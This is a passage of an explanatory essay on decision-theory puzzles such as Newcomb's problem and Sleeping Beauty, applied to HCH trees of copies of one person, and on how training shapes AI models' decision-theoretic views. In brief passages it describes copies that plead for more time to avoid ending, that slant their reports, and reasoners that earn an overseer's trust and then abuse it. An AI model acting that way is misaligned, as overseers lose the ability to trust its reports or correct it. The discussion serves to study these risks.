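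To see what this means for confidence, suppose that single answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of 1,000 unrelated people's answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. For the average of Hugh's 1,000 copies, it would be about 14 points, because the copies share Hugh's hunches and another person's copies would share different ones.

Hugh would do better to use other people. If he divided the same 1,000 places among ten unrelated people, with 100 copies of each, the bracket would fall to 0.5/10 + 0.5/1,000 = 0.0505, and the group would be worth about 20 independent opinions. But real people are rarely unrelated in this sense. If shared teachers and reading made the views of decision theorists correlate at 0.3, the 48 in the survey would be worth about three independent opinions.

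Nobody knows r for copies of a person, and it must vary with the question. It is low for slips in multiplication, so comparing copies will catch nearly all of them. It is probably close to 1 for how strongly the dominance argument attracts Hugh, because every copy starts with the same attraction. If 990 of 1,000 copies report that two-boxing is right, Hugh should take this mainly as information about himself.

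### Why a search is different from a vote

The root in HCH can read the copies' reasons as well as count their verdicts, so it does not have to average their answers. On some questions averaging would be silly. If half the copies gave Beauty a credence of 1/2 and the other half 1/3, the average would be 5/12, which nobody defends.

This matters most when an argument is hard to find and easy to check. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof that settles some question. If the copies search independently, 1,000 of them have a 63% chance of finding it, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. One success is enough, because the finder can send the proof up the tree for others to check line by line. A poll would count the finder as one vote in a thousand. Correlation does less harm here, unless the proof needs an idea that Hugh would never consider, in which case no number of copies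 will find it.

Hugh can also make his copies differ on purpose. He can assign half of them to defend taking one box and half to defend taking two, or have some start from the boxes in the attic and others from the dilemma against a copy. Unlike a survey respondent, who sees one wording once, he can put a question in several wordings and see whether his own answer changes as easily as people's answers did in the game show experiments.

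These methods help with the parts of the puzzles that have proofs, such as which bets a halfer will accept. When the copies have to judge whether a sure loss makes someone irrational, or whether it is foolish to pass up $1,000, they have no proof to check line by line. The root then has to weigh opinions, and the limit of 1/r applies again.

### Why different people's trees might agree

These disputes are young, and few people have worked on them. Nozick's paper appeared in 1969, Elga's in 2000 and functional decision theory in 2017. Two-fifths of the philosophers in the 2020 survey either skipped Newcomb's problem or did not know it well enough to answer. If each of the 48 decision theorists had spent ten full years on it, the total would be 480 years, compared with about three million in the ten-level tree discussed under Christiano's post.

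Even this small effort has made some positions hard to defend. Briggs's and Conitzer's bets count against most pairings of a credence with a decision theory, and Ackermans's dream argument makes Lewis's version of the halfer view very hard to hold. These results can persuade people who dislike the conclusions, because both sides can follow every step. The game show experiments suggest that some disagreement outside philosophy is mere misunderstanding, which deliberation should remove. Many people also have no view to give up, since 40% of respondents were undecided about Beauty.

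The trees could agree on a new theory rather than vindicate an existing one. Every current theory of choice has a weakness that its own supporters admit or find awkward. Functional decision theory lacks an account of impossible suppositions, for example, and Schwarz was perplexed by the three pilots. A new theory that explained why two-boxing seems right in the attic and cooperating seems right against a copy might win over people from both camps. No one has found such a theory, but the trees would have three million years to search for one.

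### Why they might not

Most of the formal results show that a person can't keep all of a certain set of commitments, but she still has to choose which one to drop. Conitzer's bets, for example, can be a reason to give up evidential decision theory or to stop choosing bet by bet. More theorems of this kind would produce more such choices, and two people could make all of them differently without either making an error. On this view, the remaining disagreement is about first principles, and deliberation makes it clearer and more stable.

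The survey results are roughly what one would expect if this were true. Specialists are less often undecided about Beauty than other philosophers, but they still disagree about Newcomb's problem after half a century, and the overall balance of views at comparable departments did not shift. Philosophers also disagree about how to evaluate first principles. In the 2020 survey, 49% counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, while 29% rejected it. A Hugh from the first group would give his copies different instructions about what to treat as evidence than a Hugh from the second.

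Of the 995 philosophers who answered, 70% also accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, one person's HCH could recommend taking one box and another's could recommend taking two, without either tree having failed. That would be tolerable if Hugh wanted to know only what he would think on reflection, which is all that Christiano's definition promises, but it would disappoint him if he hoped to learn which choice is correct.

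The argument from first principles is the stronger one for Newcomb's problem as it now stands, because both sides already agree on the facts and the calculations. More theorems about the existing theories will probably not change many minds. Agreement would require something that changed how compelling people find the principles themselves, such as the new theory that supporters of convergence hope for, and there is no good way to estimate how likely Hugh's copies are to find one. The prospects are better for Sleeping Beauty, since so many people are undecided, though two trees that disagreed about Newcomb's problem might disagree about Beauty for that reason alone.

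## What copies of one person face inside HCH

The copies in an HCH tree are also in the kinds of situations their puzzles describe. Each copy reasons much as the others do, so his choice is evidence about theirs, and he may not be able to tell which copy he is. He has to act on some view of both matters before the tree has produced an answer about either. Published discussions of HCH touch on this only briefly, so the examples and numbers below are illustrations with no published source, except where they come from a named person.

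### Whether to check one's work

Suppose each copy asks ten questions and the questions stop three levels below the root, so the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. Before he answers, each copy can go through his work a second time. This is tedious, and he counts it as a loss of 1 in whatever units he uses for the things he cares about. It also adds 0.01 to the value of the final answer, which every copy cares about.

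The copies face a prisoner's dilemma with 1,111 players, all copies of one person. A copy who follows CDT skips the check because it would gain him only 0.01 and he would give up 1 to do it. He would skip it even if he knew that everyone else was checking, because his own check would add no more than that. All 1,111 copies reason this way, so nobody checks. A copy who follows EDT and expects every other copy to choose as he does counts 1,111 × 0.01 = 11.11, subtracts the 1 he gives up, and does the check. Each copy in the EDT tree ends up 10.11 better off than each copy in the CDT tree.

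Schwarz's remedy for that dilemma, an agent who follows CDT and cares about others, doesn't work here. In the dilemma, cooperating gives the other player a million dollars of her own. In HCH, all the copies already value the same final answer, so caring about the others only adds their tedium to the reasons against checking. A copy who counted everyone's tedium would weigh 1,111 units of it against a benefit of 11.11 and hope that nobody checked. The Hugh who receives the answer feels none of the tedium, so he would want them all to check.

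EDT may not make the copies careful either. They all start with the same dislike of tedium, and a copy who notices it in himself can already predict that the others are reluctant to check. His final choice then gives him little more evidence about theirs. This is the tickle defence again, and here it removes his reason to check.

### When the copies see different questions

Copies in a real tree don't face identical choices. One multiplies 3 by 5019 while another compares theories of choice. Suppose that learning of his own decision to check would raise a copy's credence that any given other copy checks by d. Under EDT, checking is then worth

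0.01 × (1 + 1,110 × d) − 1

This is positive when d is above about 0.09. At d = 0.2, checking is worth 1.23, and at d = 0.05 it is worth −0.435. So even a fairly weak correlation can give him a reason to check.

It is probably uneven as well. Suppose questions on the same level resemble each other, and each copy treats his choice as evidence only about his own level. A copy on the bottom level counts 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and checks. The hundred copies one level up count exactly 1, so they could either check or not. The ten copies below the root count 0.1 and the root counts 0.01, so they skip the check. If the hard philosophical judgments stay near the top, the copies who make them skip the check, while the copies doing arithmetic at the bottom check their work.

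Under FDT, a copy asks which other copies run his procedure. This is no easier to answer, because it depends on which accurate description of the procedure he uses. Hardly any other copy runs "what Hugh does on reading this exact question", but every copy runs "how Hugh decides whether to check his work". Updateless copies can avoid the problem by choosing one policy for every question they might receive, but the theory is much better developed for agents in identical positions. Armstrong found that a few principles settle many anthropic problems with identical agents but fail when the agents differ. He extended the approach to cover those cases, and claimed that the result had practical advantages, not that it was the ideal theory. The post *SUDT*, which presents a simplified updateless theory, says that very symmetric games are the only ones people have any idea how to solve this way.

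Hugh can avoid settling any of this by resolving, the evening before the tree starts, that every copy will check, provided each copy keeps the resolution. Every copy will remember it, and even a causal decision theorist would approve of making it, because it could cause 1,111 checks. But each copy at his desk again sees a gain of 0.01 and a loss of 1. Unless the discomfort of breaking his word is at least 0.99, he skips the check, much as the hitchhiker refuses to pay once he is in town.

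Changing how the copies work would be safer. A copy could send the check to someone else as a separate question, so that checking is that person's whole task. Or he could discard any answer that arrives without evidence of a check, which gives anyone who wants his answer used an ordinary causal reason to check it. Both rules take time or places in the tree, and they work only in situations that Hugh foresaw, but they depend much less on which decision theory he follows.

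### Which Hugh is reading the question

In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked whether the copy at level n knows that he is at level n. The definition gives him no such information. Every copy remembers Hugh's life and believes he is sitting at Hugh's desk. In the tree of 1,111 nodes, 1,000 are leaves, so a copy with no other clue should be 90% confident that he is a leaf and assign a probability of only 1 in 1,111 to being the root.

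A copy of Hugh may be able to guess his place in the tree from the question he receives. Nobody would build HCH to find 3 × 5019, so a copy who gets that question is probably far down the tree. "Should I take one box?" could have come from outside or from another copy. A copy at the bottom learns his position when he tries to consult HCH and finds that he can't. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could also pass down a number showing how finely he had divided the question, or the whole chain of questions above it. He meant this as a guard against circular chains of questions, but it would also tell each copy where he is in the tree.

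Hugh has a harder time telling whether he is flesh and blood. Suppose he knows that someone flipped a fair coin to decide whether to put the question to the flesh-and-blood Hugh in person or to the tree. His credence that he is flesh and blood depends on the counting principle he uses and on whether he can see that the question is the original one, since only one node in the tree gets a question marked as the original.

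| Principle and reference class | Question gives no clue | Question marked as the original |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1,111 to 1 that he is in the tree | Even odds |
| SSA, counting only those who answer questions | Even odds | 1,111 to 1 that he is flesh and blood |
| SSA, also counting a million other people who exist either way | About 1,110 to 1 that he is in the tree | Almost even odds |

The biological Hugh has the same evidence as his copies, so he reaches the same conclusion. If accepting SIA makes the copies 99.9% sure that they are simulated, it makes him 99.9% sure that he is simulated too.

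Someone who believed this might stop caring about next week. That would be harmless if it only changed what he ate, but he might also put less effort into his answer. Suppose that taking extra care loses him 1 unit of utility. The benefit is 5 if he is flesh and blood, because his answer goes directly into the world, and 0.01 if he is in the tree. A Hugh who follows CDT and SIA expects a benefit of about 0.014, so he doesn't take the extra care. A Hugh who follows CDT and SSA, counting only those who answer, expects a benefit of about 2.5, so he does. The Hugh who follows SIA is therefore careless even when he is flesh and blood and no one will check his answer.

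A planner like Armstrong's doesn't need the credence, because taking care is the better policy whether one person or the tree gets the question. If one person gets it, he gains 5 by taking care and gives up 1. If the tree gets it and every copy takes care, each copy gains 11.11 and gives up 1. Hugh could therefore tell himself to always answer as if his words were going directly into the world.

A copy of Hugh might also want something for himself. In weak HCH, a copy's work ends when he hands in his answer, and a copy who realizes this might delay answering or use his answer to plead for more time. This can happen even if the imitation is perfect, because if Hugh would plead when he thought he was simulated, a perfect copy would too. Hugh has to know what the machine does to use it, so he can't avoid the thought by forgetting.

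Consulting the machine also creates people in Hugh's position. *Simulation argument meets decision theory* presents a similar choice. A person can press "sim", which creates 1,000 simulated copies of her, or "not sim", which creates none. Each copy faces a choice she can't distinguish from the original person's, though her buttons create nobody. The original gets 1 for pressing "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim". A copy gets 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim". Everyone cares only about her own payoff.

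Pressing "sim" gives her 0.1 more whether she is the original or a copy, so under CDT she presses it. Under EDT, she reasons that if she presses "sim", everyone like her does too, so she is almost certainly a copy. Her expected payoff is then (1 + 1,000 × 0.2) ÷ 1,001, or about 0.2. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and gets 0.9. For a planner, "sim" is better if she is planning for the original alone, and "not sim" is better if she is planning for the average person who will face the choice.

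Hugh's machine has a similar button, and a Hugh who follows evidential decision theory could have a strange reason not to use the machine. If he is the kind of person who never consults it, then nobody sits below the root, and he is much more likely to be the flesh-and-blood Hugh. So if he would rather be that Hugh, not consulting the machine is good news, though it leaves him without help on his question.

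### More than one machine fits the definition

A machine can satisfy J = R[J] and still be worthless, as the answer that spreads like a virus showed. In the discussion of Christiano's post, cousin_it suggested a subtler case, a machine irrationally convinced that God exists and that no one can communicate the proof. He also asked whether an approximation of HCH would reach the right solution. Christiano agreed that if the questions aren't well-founded, meaning that a chain of them can go on forever or loop back to its start, there is a whole class of solutions even once you have specified Hugh. He thought that if one of them is bad, people would have to rule it out, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

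Even ordinary caution can produce several solutions. Suppose Hugh is willing to check his work as long as the other copies check theirs. He asks the machine, "Do the copies check their work?", then acts on the answer and repeats it. A machine that always answers yes is right, because the copies then check their work, and one that always answers no is also right, because they then skip the check. Hugh is the same in both cases, so nothing about him determines which machine he has.

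A limit on depth removes this ambiguity. The leaves have no machine, so Hugh's unaided judgment determines their answers. Those determine the answers of the copies above them, and so on up to the root. In the notation of Christiano's early essay, J₀ is Hugh working alone, and each further level is Jₙ₊₁ = R[Jₙ]. Rafael Harth, a commenter, defined a version for AI training in the same way, starting with a prediction of Hugh alone, then a prediction of Hugh with that prediction's help, and so on. The unlimited version would take infinitely many rounds of training. Kennaway suggested that Hugh ask only questions smaller than his own in some well-ordered sense. Any chain of such questions must end, so this also leaves only one solution.

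But a depth limit gives the leaves a lot of influence. Suppose that Hugh always asks three copies whether two-boxing is right and adopts the majority answer. If each copy says yes with probability p, independently of the others, the copy above says yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. Without a limit, p can be 0, 1/2 or 1, since the formula returns each of these values unchanged. With a limit, the leaves determine the probability at every level above them. If an unaided Hugh says yes 60% of the time, the probability rises to 65% one level up, 72% after two levels and 99.8% after six. If he starts at 40%, it falls to 0.2% after six levels. In either case, a slight leaning at the leaves makes the root's answer nearly certain.

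Hugh could defer less. Suppose that nine times in ten he repeats what one copy tells him, and otherwise relies on his own opinion, which favours two boxes 60% of the time. If p is the probability that he answers "two boxes", a self-consistent p must satisfy p = 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.6, and the only solution is 0.6. This removes the ambiguity, with or without a depth limit, but Hugh does no better than he would without consulting anyone. To do better, he needs copies who find arguments as well as ones who pass on verdicts.

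For some questions, the answer also depends on where the tree stops. One example is "Will the copy you consult about this answer no?" A leaf has no one to consult and guesses yes. The copy above him hears yes and correctly answers no. The next one up hears no and correctly answers yes. Adding a level changes the root's answer, even though every copy who had someone to consult answered correctly.

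### Dividing work among identical people

Suppose two copies of Hugh sit in separate rooms and each chooses heads or tails. If they win by choosing the same side, each can pick heads, perhaps because it comes first in the alphabet, and know that the other will too. If they win by choosing different sides, the same reasoning makes them lose every time. Their best plan is then for each to toss a coin, which wins half the time if the tosses are independent. The second game is the same as the first with one player's labels swapped, but in it the similarity that helped the copies agree to check their work is a disadvantage.

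An HCH tree often needs its copies to do different things. If the root sends ten copies the message "Find a promising approach to the Sleeping Beauty problem", they may all return with the same approach. If each picks one of ten approaches at random, they will cover about 6.5 of them on average. The root can cover all ten by numbering them and assigning one to each copy.

This works less well for copies on different branches. Vaniver pointed out in the discussion of Christiano's post that copies in a tree could prove the same lemma thousands of times, because they communicate mainly with whoever is directly above or below them. Strong HCH's shared memory would let them keep a list of claimed lemmas. But identical copies who read the list at the same moment will see the same gaps and claim the same lemma. They could break the tie by each tossing a coin 30 times and using the sequence as a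 name. Among 1,000 copies, the chance that any two share a name is about one in 2,000. Whoever runs the simulation must make the tosses independent, since copies who get the same random numbers stay identical.

However, numbering the copies makes the checking problem slightly harder, because copy 7 and copy 8 no longer have the same evidence. Copy 7 could suspect that his choice is evidence only about other copies numbered 7. Hugh can avoid this by deciding on the rule about checking before any copy has a number.

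Sometimes the copies only need to agree on one of several equally good solutions. For example, if they report their confidence in heads as odds, they can give the odds for heads or against it, as long as everyone does the same. Copies who read the same words will probably settle on the same convention. But a copy whose question mentioned tails first might settle on the other one, and the root would then read his 3 to 1 in favour as 3 to 1 against. Better reasoning won't help, because neither convention is more rational than the other. Hugh has to have chosen one beforehand, or the copies need a way to ask which one to use.

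### A tree that already acts on an answer

Suppose Hugh asks HCH which decision theory he should follow. The copies of him who work on the question must also decide whether to check their work, whom to trust and what to report. They make those decisions using whatever theory Hugh already follows, even if he couldn't name it.

The decision theory that the copies follow often does no harm, because CDT, EDT and FDT would have them act in the same way. If separate copies do the checking, for example, all three lead to much the same search. In other cases the harm is serious but doesn't bias the answer towards any theory. Suppose the answer relies on a chain of 1,111 steps, with one copy doing each step. Each copy gets his step wrong 1% of the time if he doesn't check it and 0.1% of the time if he does. The chain is right about 33% of the time with checks and about once in 70,000 times without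 them. Copies who followed CDT and skipped the check would produce a very unreliable answer, but their mistakes would not systematically favour CDT. Hugh could notice the problem by running the tree again and seeing the answer change.

A bias is more likely when a copy's theory affects what he chooses to report, because reporting is an act with consequences. A copy who follows CDT may be convinced that two-boxing is rational, but also know that if no predictor has examined the flesh-and-blood Hugh yet, Hugh would end up richer as a committed one-boxer. He then has a causal reason to send up the best case he can for one-boxing and leave out his doubts. If a copy who follows EDT concludes that copies should do the tedious check, the others have probably concluded the same, so he is tempted to accept that conclusion as good news whether or not the arguments support it. Hugh's honesty, rather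 than his decision theory, protects the tree if he cares more about answering honestly than about any of these benefits.

Christiano contrasts deliberation with trial and error, in which a predictor tries many methods and trusts those that have worked. Trial and error works eventually, but goal-directed reasoners can earn the predictor's trust and then abuse it, much like the intruders in the universal prior. In deliberation, the aims come from the person who started it, and if that person is strong enough, they may be able to control how ideas are selected within it. The drawback, according to Christiano, is that nobody knows whether deliberation works.

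He does not assume that a tree of well-meaning people is safe. In a large enough group, ideas compete and the ones that spread best survive, and the result may act as if it had beliefs of its own. He proposes that a question-answering system should be better informed than any particular process it has to deal with. If a process proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, the system would know about the backdoor. Meeting this standard would give us no reason to expect the trick to succeed, which is weaker than a guarantee that it will fail.

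Even a copy who understands that a message is meant to frighten him into passing it on may do so if his decision theory advises giving in to credible threats. An updateless copy might refuse, and a sender who expected this would have less reason to threaten him. A tree's safety may therefore depend partly on how it answers Hugh's question. Hugh could tell his copies to refuse questions about decision theory, which would protect them from some dangerous arguments, but he would then have to deal with a real rival's threats without their help.

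The copies can't always correct a mistaken belief by observing how the tree behaves. Suppose each copy believes that his choice about checking is unrelated to what the others choose, and skips the check because it seems like too much effort. He then sees careless work from the others, which is what he expected, since he assumed they would skip it for the same reason. The belief is wrong, but he would discover this only by checking and seeing that the others had checked too, and none of them ever checks.

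A correct discovery may also come too late to change how the copies work. HCH extends one person at one moment, so every copy starts with the habits Hugh had at that moment. When a copy works out that copies should check their work, he tells the copy above him, while those beside and below him carry on as before. The root might report that everyone ought to check, even though none of the 1,110 copies below him had done so. For the copies to start out checking their work, Hugh would have to accept the conclusion himself and then run a new tree, whose copies would have his new habits.

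Hugh could use this to find out whether his starting theory matters. He would run one tree whose copies search using causal decision theory (CDT) and another whose copies search using evidential decision theory (EDT), and ask both which theory to follow. If they agree, the starting theory probably did little harm, though both trees still share Hugh's sense of which arguments are good. If each recommends its own theory, the answer depends on where he started. The CDT tree might also recommend EDT while the EDT tree recommends CDT, in which case a Hugh who always took his latest tree's advice would switch back and forth for as long as he kept asking.

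## How AI systems acquire answers, and what they now say

Hugh's copies begin with whatever decision theory Hugh already follows. An AI system also begins with one, at least implicitly, though its developers may never have chosen it. The system picks up habits of choice from its training text, the people who rate its answers and the rewards it receives for its actions. Researchers have worked out how some of these influences should affect choices in Newcomb-like problems, and have started asking the systems about such problems directly.

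### When an overseer keeps score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different acts, and training makes those that score well more likely. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considered an agent that cares only about its score from an overseer, who tries to estimate how much good each act did. The agent uses one decision theory to choose an act and the overseer uses another to estimate the act's value, and the two theories may conflict.

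Suppose an AI agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and an overseer scores its choice. If the overseer counts the winnings before scoring, the score equals the money won, whatever decision theory she holds. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) therefore takes both boxes, and one that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) takes one.

If the overseer never sees the money, she has to estimate it from the agent's choice. If she uses EDT, she scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. The agent's choice causes its score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If she uses CDT, her credence that the box is full is the same whatever the agent does, so she scores two-boxing $1,000 higher, and even an EDT agent takes both.

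| | Overseer sees the winnings | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT agent, EDT overseer** | Two boxes | One box |
| **EDT agent, CDT overseer** | One box | Two boxes |

So the agent's decision theory determines its choice when the overseer looks at the results, and the overseer's theory determines it when she looks only at the act. In the second case, an overseer who believes in CDT has to choose between scoring accurately and teaching the agent to choose as she thinks it should. She agrees that an agent who took one box has probably won a million, but if she gives an honest estimate of the winnings, she teaches the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake.

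Christiano, who proposed agents of this kind, wanted the overseer to judge only the act. If Hugh were the overseer, the agent would then take on his decision theory. Oesterheld points out that scoring an act before its results are known also makes the scores less accurate, which may slow learning. His proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a picture of the world and follows CDT or EDT. He left open which theory, if any, real learning algorithms follow.

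### Learning from winnings

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) answers part of that question for a common family of algorithms. These keep a running estimate of each act's reward and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. The paper's environments respond to the agent's policy, meaning its general tendency to choose one way or another, as well as to its individual acts.

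Their everyday example is a self-driving car. If engineers make a car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, the careful days probably look better, because accidents fall and trips take only a little longer. But once many of these cars are on the road and people know they drive cautiously, other drivers cut them off. Always driving carefully then adds much more time to trips than the experiment suggested.

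In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the agent's probability p of taking one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The average payoffs are:

one box: 10p

two boxes: 10p + 5

the agent's overall average: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Whatever p is, two-boxing averages 5 more than one-boxing in the agent's records, so the agent two-boxes more often. But its overall average falls as p falls, from 10 if it always one-boxes to 5 if it always two-boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent like this settles on a policy and never entirely stops trying the alternatives, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is the best one given that policy. In this game, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

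There are exceptions. An agent that stops experimenting can get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay. In some other games, the agent never settles on a choice. If the predictor foresees each choice instead of the agent's general tendency, this is an ordinary learning problem. With a good predictor, one-boxing would pay the agent far more, so it would learn to take one box.

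The same algorithm can therefore appear to follow CDT or EDT, depending on what the predictor responds to. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on this result with an agent for small Newcomb-like problems. The agent plans for the worst possibility it is considering.

### Teaching a model to defect against itself

Developers often train language models by sampling several answers to the same prompt and making the ones that score above the group's average more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, posted in August 2026, reports the results of training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, this way on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself.

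If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the defector gets 2. The researchers wrote 32 stories with this structure. In one, two stallholders at a one-day fair each decide whether to keep their price or cut it, and the model reads in the prompt that the other vendor is the same model reading the same sheet.

At each training step, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each story and scored every answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Suppose a share q of the answers cooperate. Ignoring the small correction for not playing against oneself, the scores are:

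cooperator: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

defector: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q

group average: q × (2q − 1) + (1 − q) × 2q = q

A defector scores about 1 more than a cooperator whatever the share of cooperators, q, so training makes defection more likely. But the group's average score equals q, so scores fall as more of the group defects. With 12 cooperators out of 16, each cooperator scores 0.47, each defector scores 1.6, and the average is 0.75. If all 16 defect, each scores 0, whereas each would score 1 if all cooperated.

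The problem is that training compares answers only within a group and never compares a cooperative group with an uncooperative one. The same model produces all 16 answers but draws each one separately, so once its general tendency is fixed, whether one answer cooperates gives no further evidence about the others. The tickle defence relies on the same point. If the researchers had paired each answer with an exact duplicate of itself, cooperators would have scored 1 and defectors 0, and the same method would have taught cooperation.

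The researchers trained the model for 70 steps, until its behaviour stopped changing. When they then asked it abstract questions, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about decision-theoretic opinions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. This was a net change on about 32% of the questions where it had agreed only with EDT.

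The model's new opinions depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it agreed in none of 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18. But when the researchers asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it seemed to persuade itself that cooperating is rational, as most of the forum believes.

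This shows that such training can change a model's stated philosophy, but not that it does so in commercial products. The researchers tested one model in a very simple setting designed to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train on copies playing this exact game. Training with several interacting agents could create a similar pressure on a much larger scale, but the pressure might be weaker and noisier, and other training might easily override it. The researchers have no good estimate of the pressure's size in practice.

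Even so, the result matters for anyone who would treat a model's opinion as the outcome of deliberation. Kimi received points for defecting, and its answers to philosophical questions changed too, although nobody had given it a new argument for CDT.

### Testing skill separately from opinion

The 130 attitude questions come from DTBench, a benchmark by Oesterheld and others that tests reasoning about Newcomb-like problems, especially ones in which a system deals with copies or accurate predictions of itself. They ask what one should do where the theories disagree. DTBench also has 407 capability questions with agreed answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right, and a second expert checked every answer.

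These questions have become easy for AI systems. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, which leaves about eight mistakes. Their index combines DTBench's capability questions with two other benchmarks to measure conceptual reasoning, by which they mean reasoning about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle in practice.

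In the benchmark that counts for 60% of the index, a model rates arguments against philosophical and strategic positions, and its ratings are compared with human ones. Another benchmark, which counts for 20%, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should not consider two claims together more likely than either one alone. DTBench makes up the remaining 20%. As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because the human ratings are noisy.

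So the best models can identify what each theory recommends almost perfectly, but they are much further from matching expert judgments about which arguments are good. Hugh's copies would probably find the first task easier too, since they could check each other's calculations. Performance on the second is harder to measure. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score largely means agreeing with her. Where several people rated the same argument, they agreed with each other much more than models agree with people, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than one person's taste. But the raters are all interested in the same questions and may share a philosophical outlook.

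### What the models answer

In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported the answers of nine models from seven companies to the question "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine took one box, although one, from Mistral, declined to answer until pressed.

In early 2026, a forum writer asked seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, about Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. All seven took one box and gave Beauty a credence of 1/3, and they were mostly more confident about Beauty. The evidence is thin, because the writer mostly asked each model once, and the models' stated confidence changed when they were asked again. After reading a series of posts defending the double halfer's position, Claude sometimes adopted it with 55% confidence.

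These two answers fit together badly if a model also bets like an evidential decision theorist, because it would then lose money on Briggs's bets however the coin lands. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) with a credence of 1/3 is just as vulnerable if she treats her choice as determining what she does at both wakings. Nobody seems to have offered the models these bets, so it isn't clear how they would fare.

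The writer also changed the prize in the opaque box from $1 million to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is now worth about $991 on average and two-boxing about $1,010. EDT and FDT therefore recommend two-boxing unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Claude still took one box, arguing that with a reliable predictor one box yields $1,001 and two boxes yield $1,000, which is right if the predictor is almost perfect. Grok calculated roughly $990 for one box and $1,010 for two but still took one, so its answer seems to come from a learned preference for one-boxing.

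Models also lean away from CDT in larger tests. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on language models and Newcomb-like problems, collected 5,760 answers from 15 models to 64 problems. On average, the models supported EDT 84% of the time. But they answered 93.8% of questions about EDT correctly and only 48.7% of questions about CDT, so some of this support may have come from models that didn't know what CDT recommends.

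That can't explain the answers of the strongest models, which can identify what CDT recommends but reject it more often than weaker models do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that Anthropic's models that did better on the capability questions agreed with EDT more often. Agreement also rose when Anthropic let a model think for longer.

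The DTBench team later compared developers and found that the correlation between capability and siding against CDT was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It was about 0.55 among OpenAI's models and 0.8 among all models together. Leaving out Anthropic's models lowered the overall correlation only to 0.78, so the trend isn't limited to one company. The team found the effect of thinking time too noisy to interpret, partly because longer thinking hardly improves the newest models' scores on the capability questions.

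### Which theory the answers fit

A model can agree with EDT on DTBench without accepting EDT. When asked for the best theory, models usually name FDT or updateless decision theory (UDT). In the Kimi study, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100. When Kimi didn't favour CDT, it also mostly named FDT or UDT.

Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory recommends. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always followed their shared recommendation. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it followed FDT in ten. Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions. But 12 cases are not many, and no expert had labelled what FDT recommends, so the count relies on the model's own interpretation of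 the theory.

Oesterheld and his colleagues wrote DTBench's attitude questions to separate EDT from CDT, so very few of them show whether a model is updateless. An updateless agent usually agrees with an ordinary evidential one, but they differ in cases such as Omega's coin toss, Parfit's hitchhiker and the termite letter in XOR blackmail.

The scoring also makes the results hard to interpret. Someone who pays in the coin toss or the hitchhiker's case agrees with neither CDT nor EDT. In XOR blackmail, only the ordinary evidential decision theorist pays, so a model that refuses because it has become updateless is scored as agreeing with CDT.

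In an analysis by the benchmark's makers, Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, did not fully agree with EDT on 17 questions, excluding those where something other than decision theory might affect the answer. Ordinary EDT differed from both updateless EDT and FDT on only two of the 17. On 13, all three theories gave the same advice and the model departed from it, so its disagreements with EDT were mostly not signs of a consistent updateless view.

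Adding FDT labels to the existing questions would help little, since the labels would nearly always match the EDT ones. The makers tentatively plan to write more questions on which updateless and ordinary agents differ. They expect it to be harder to find cases where everyone agrees that FDT and updateless EDT give different answers, because people dispute what FDT recommends in unusual cases, partly because it lacks the account of impossible suppositions that Schwarz complained was missing.

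### Why stronger models lean away from CDT

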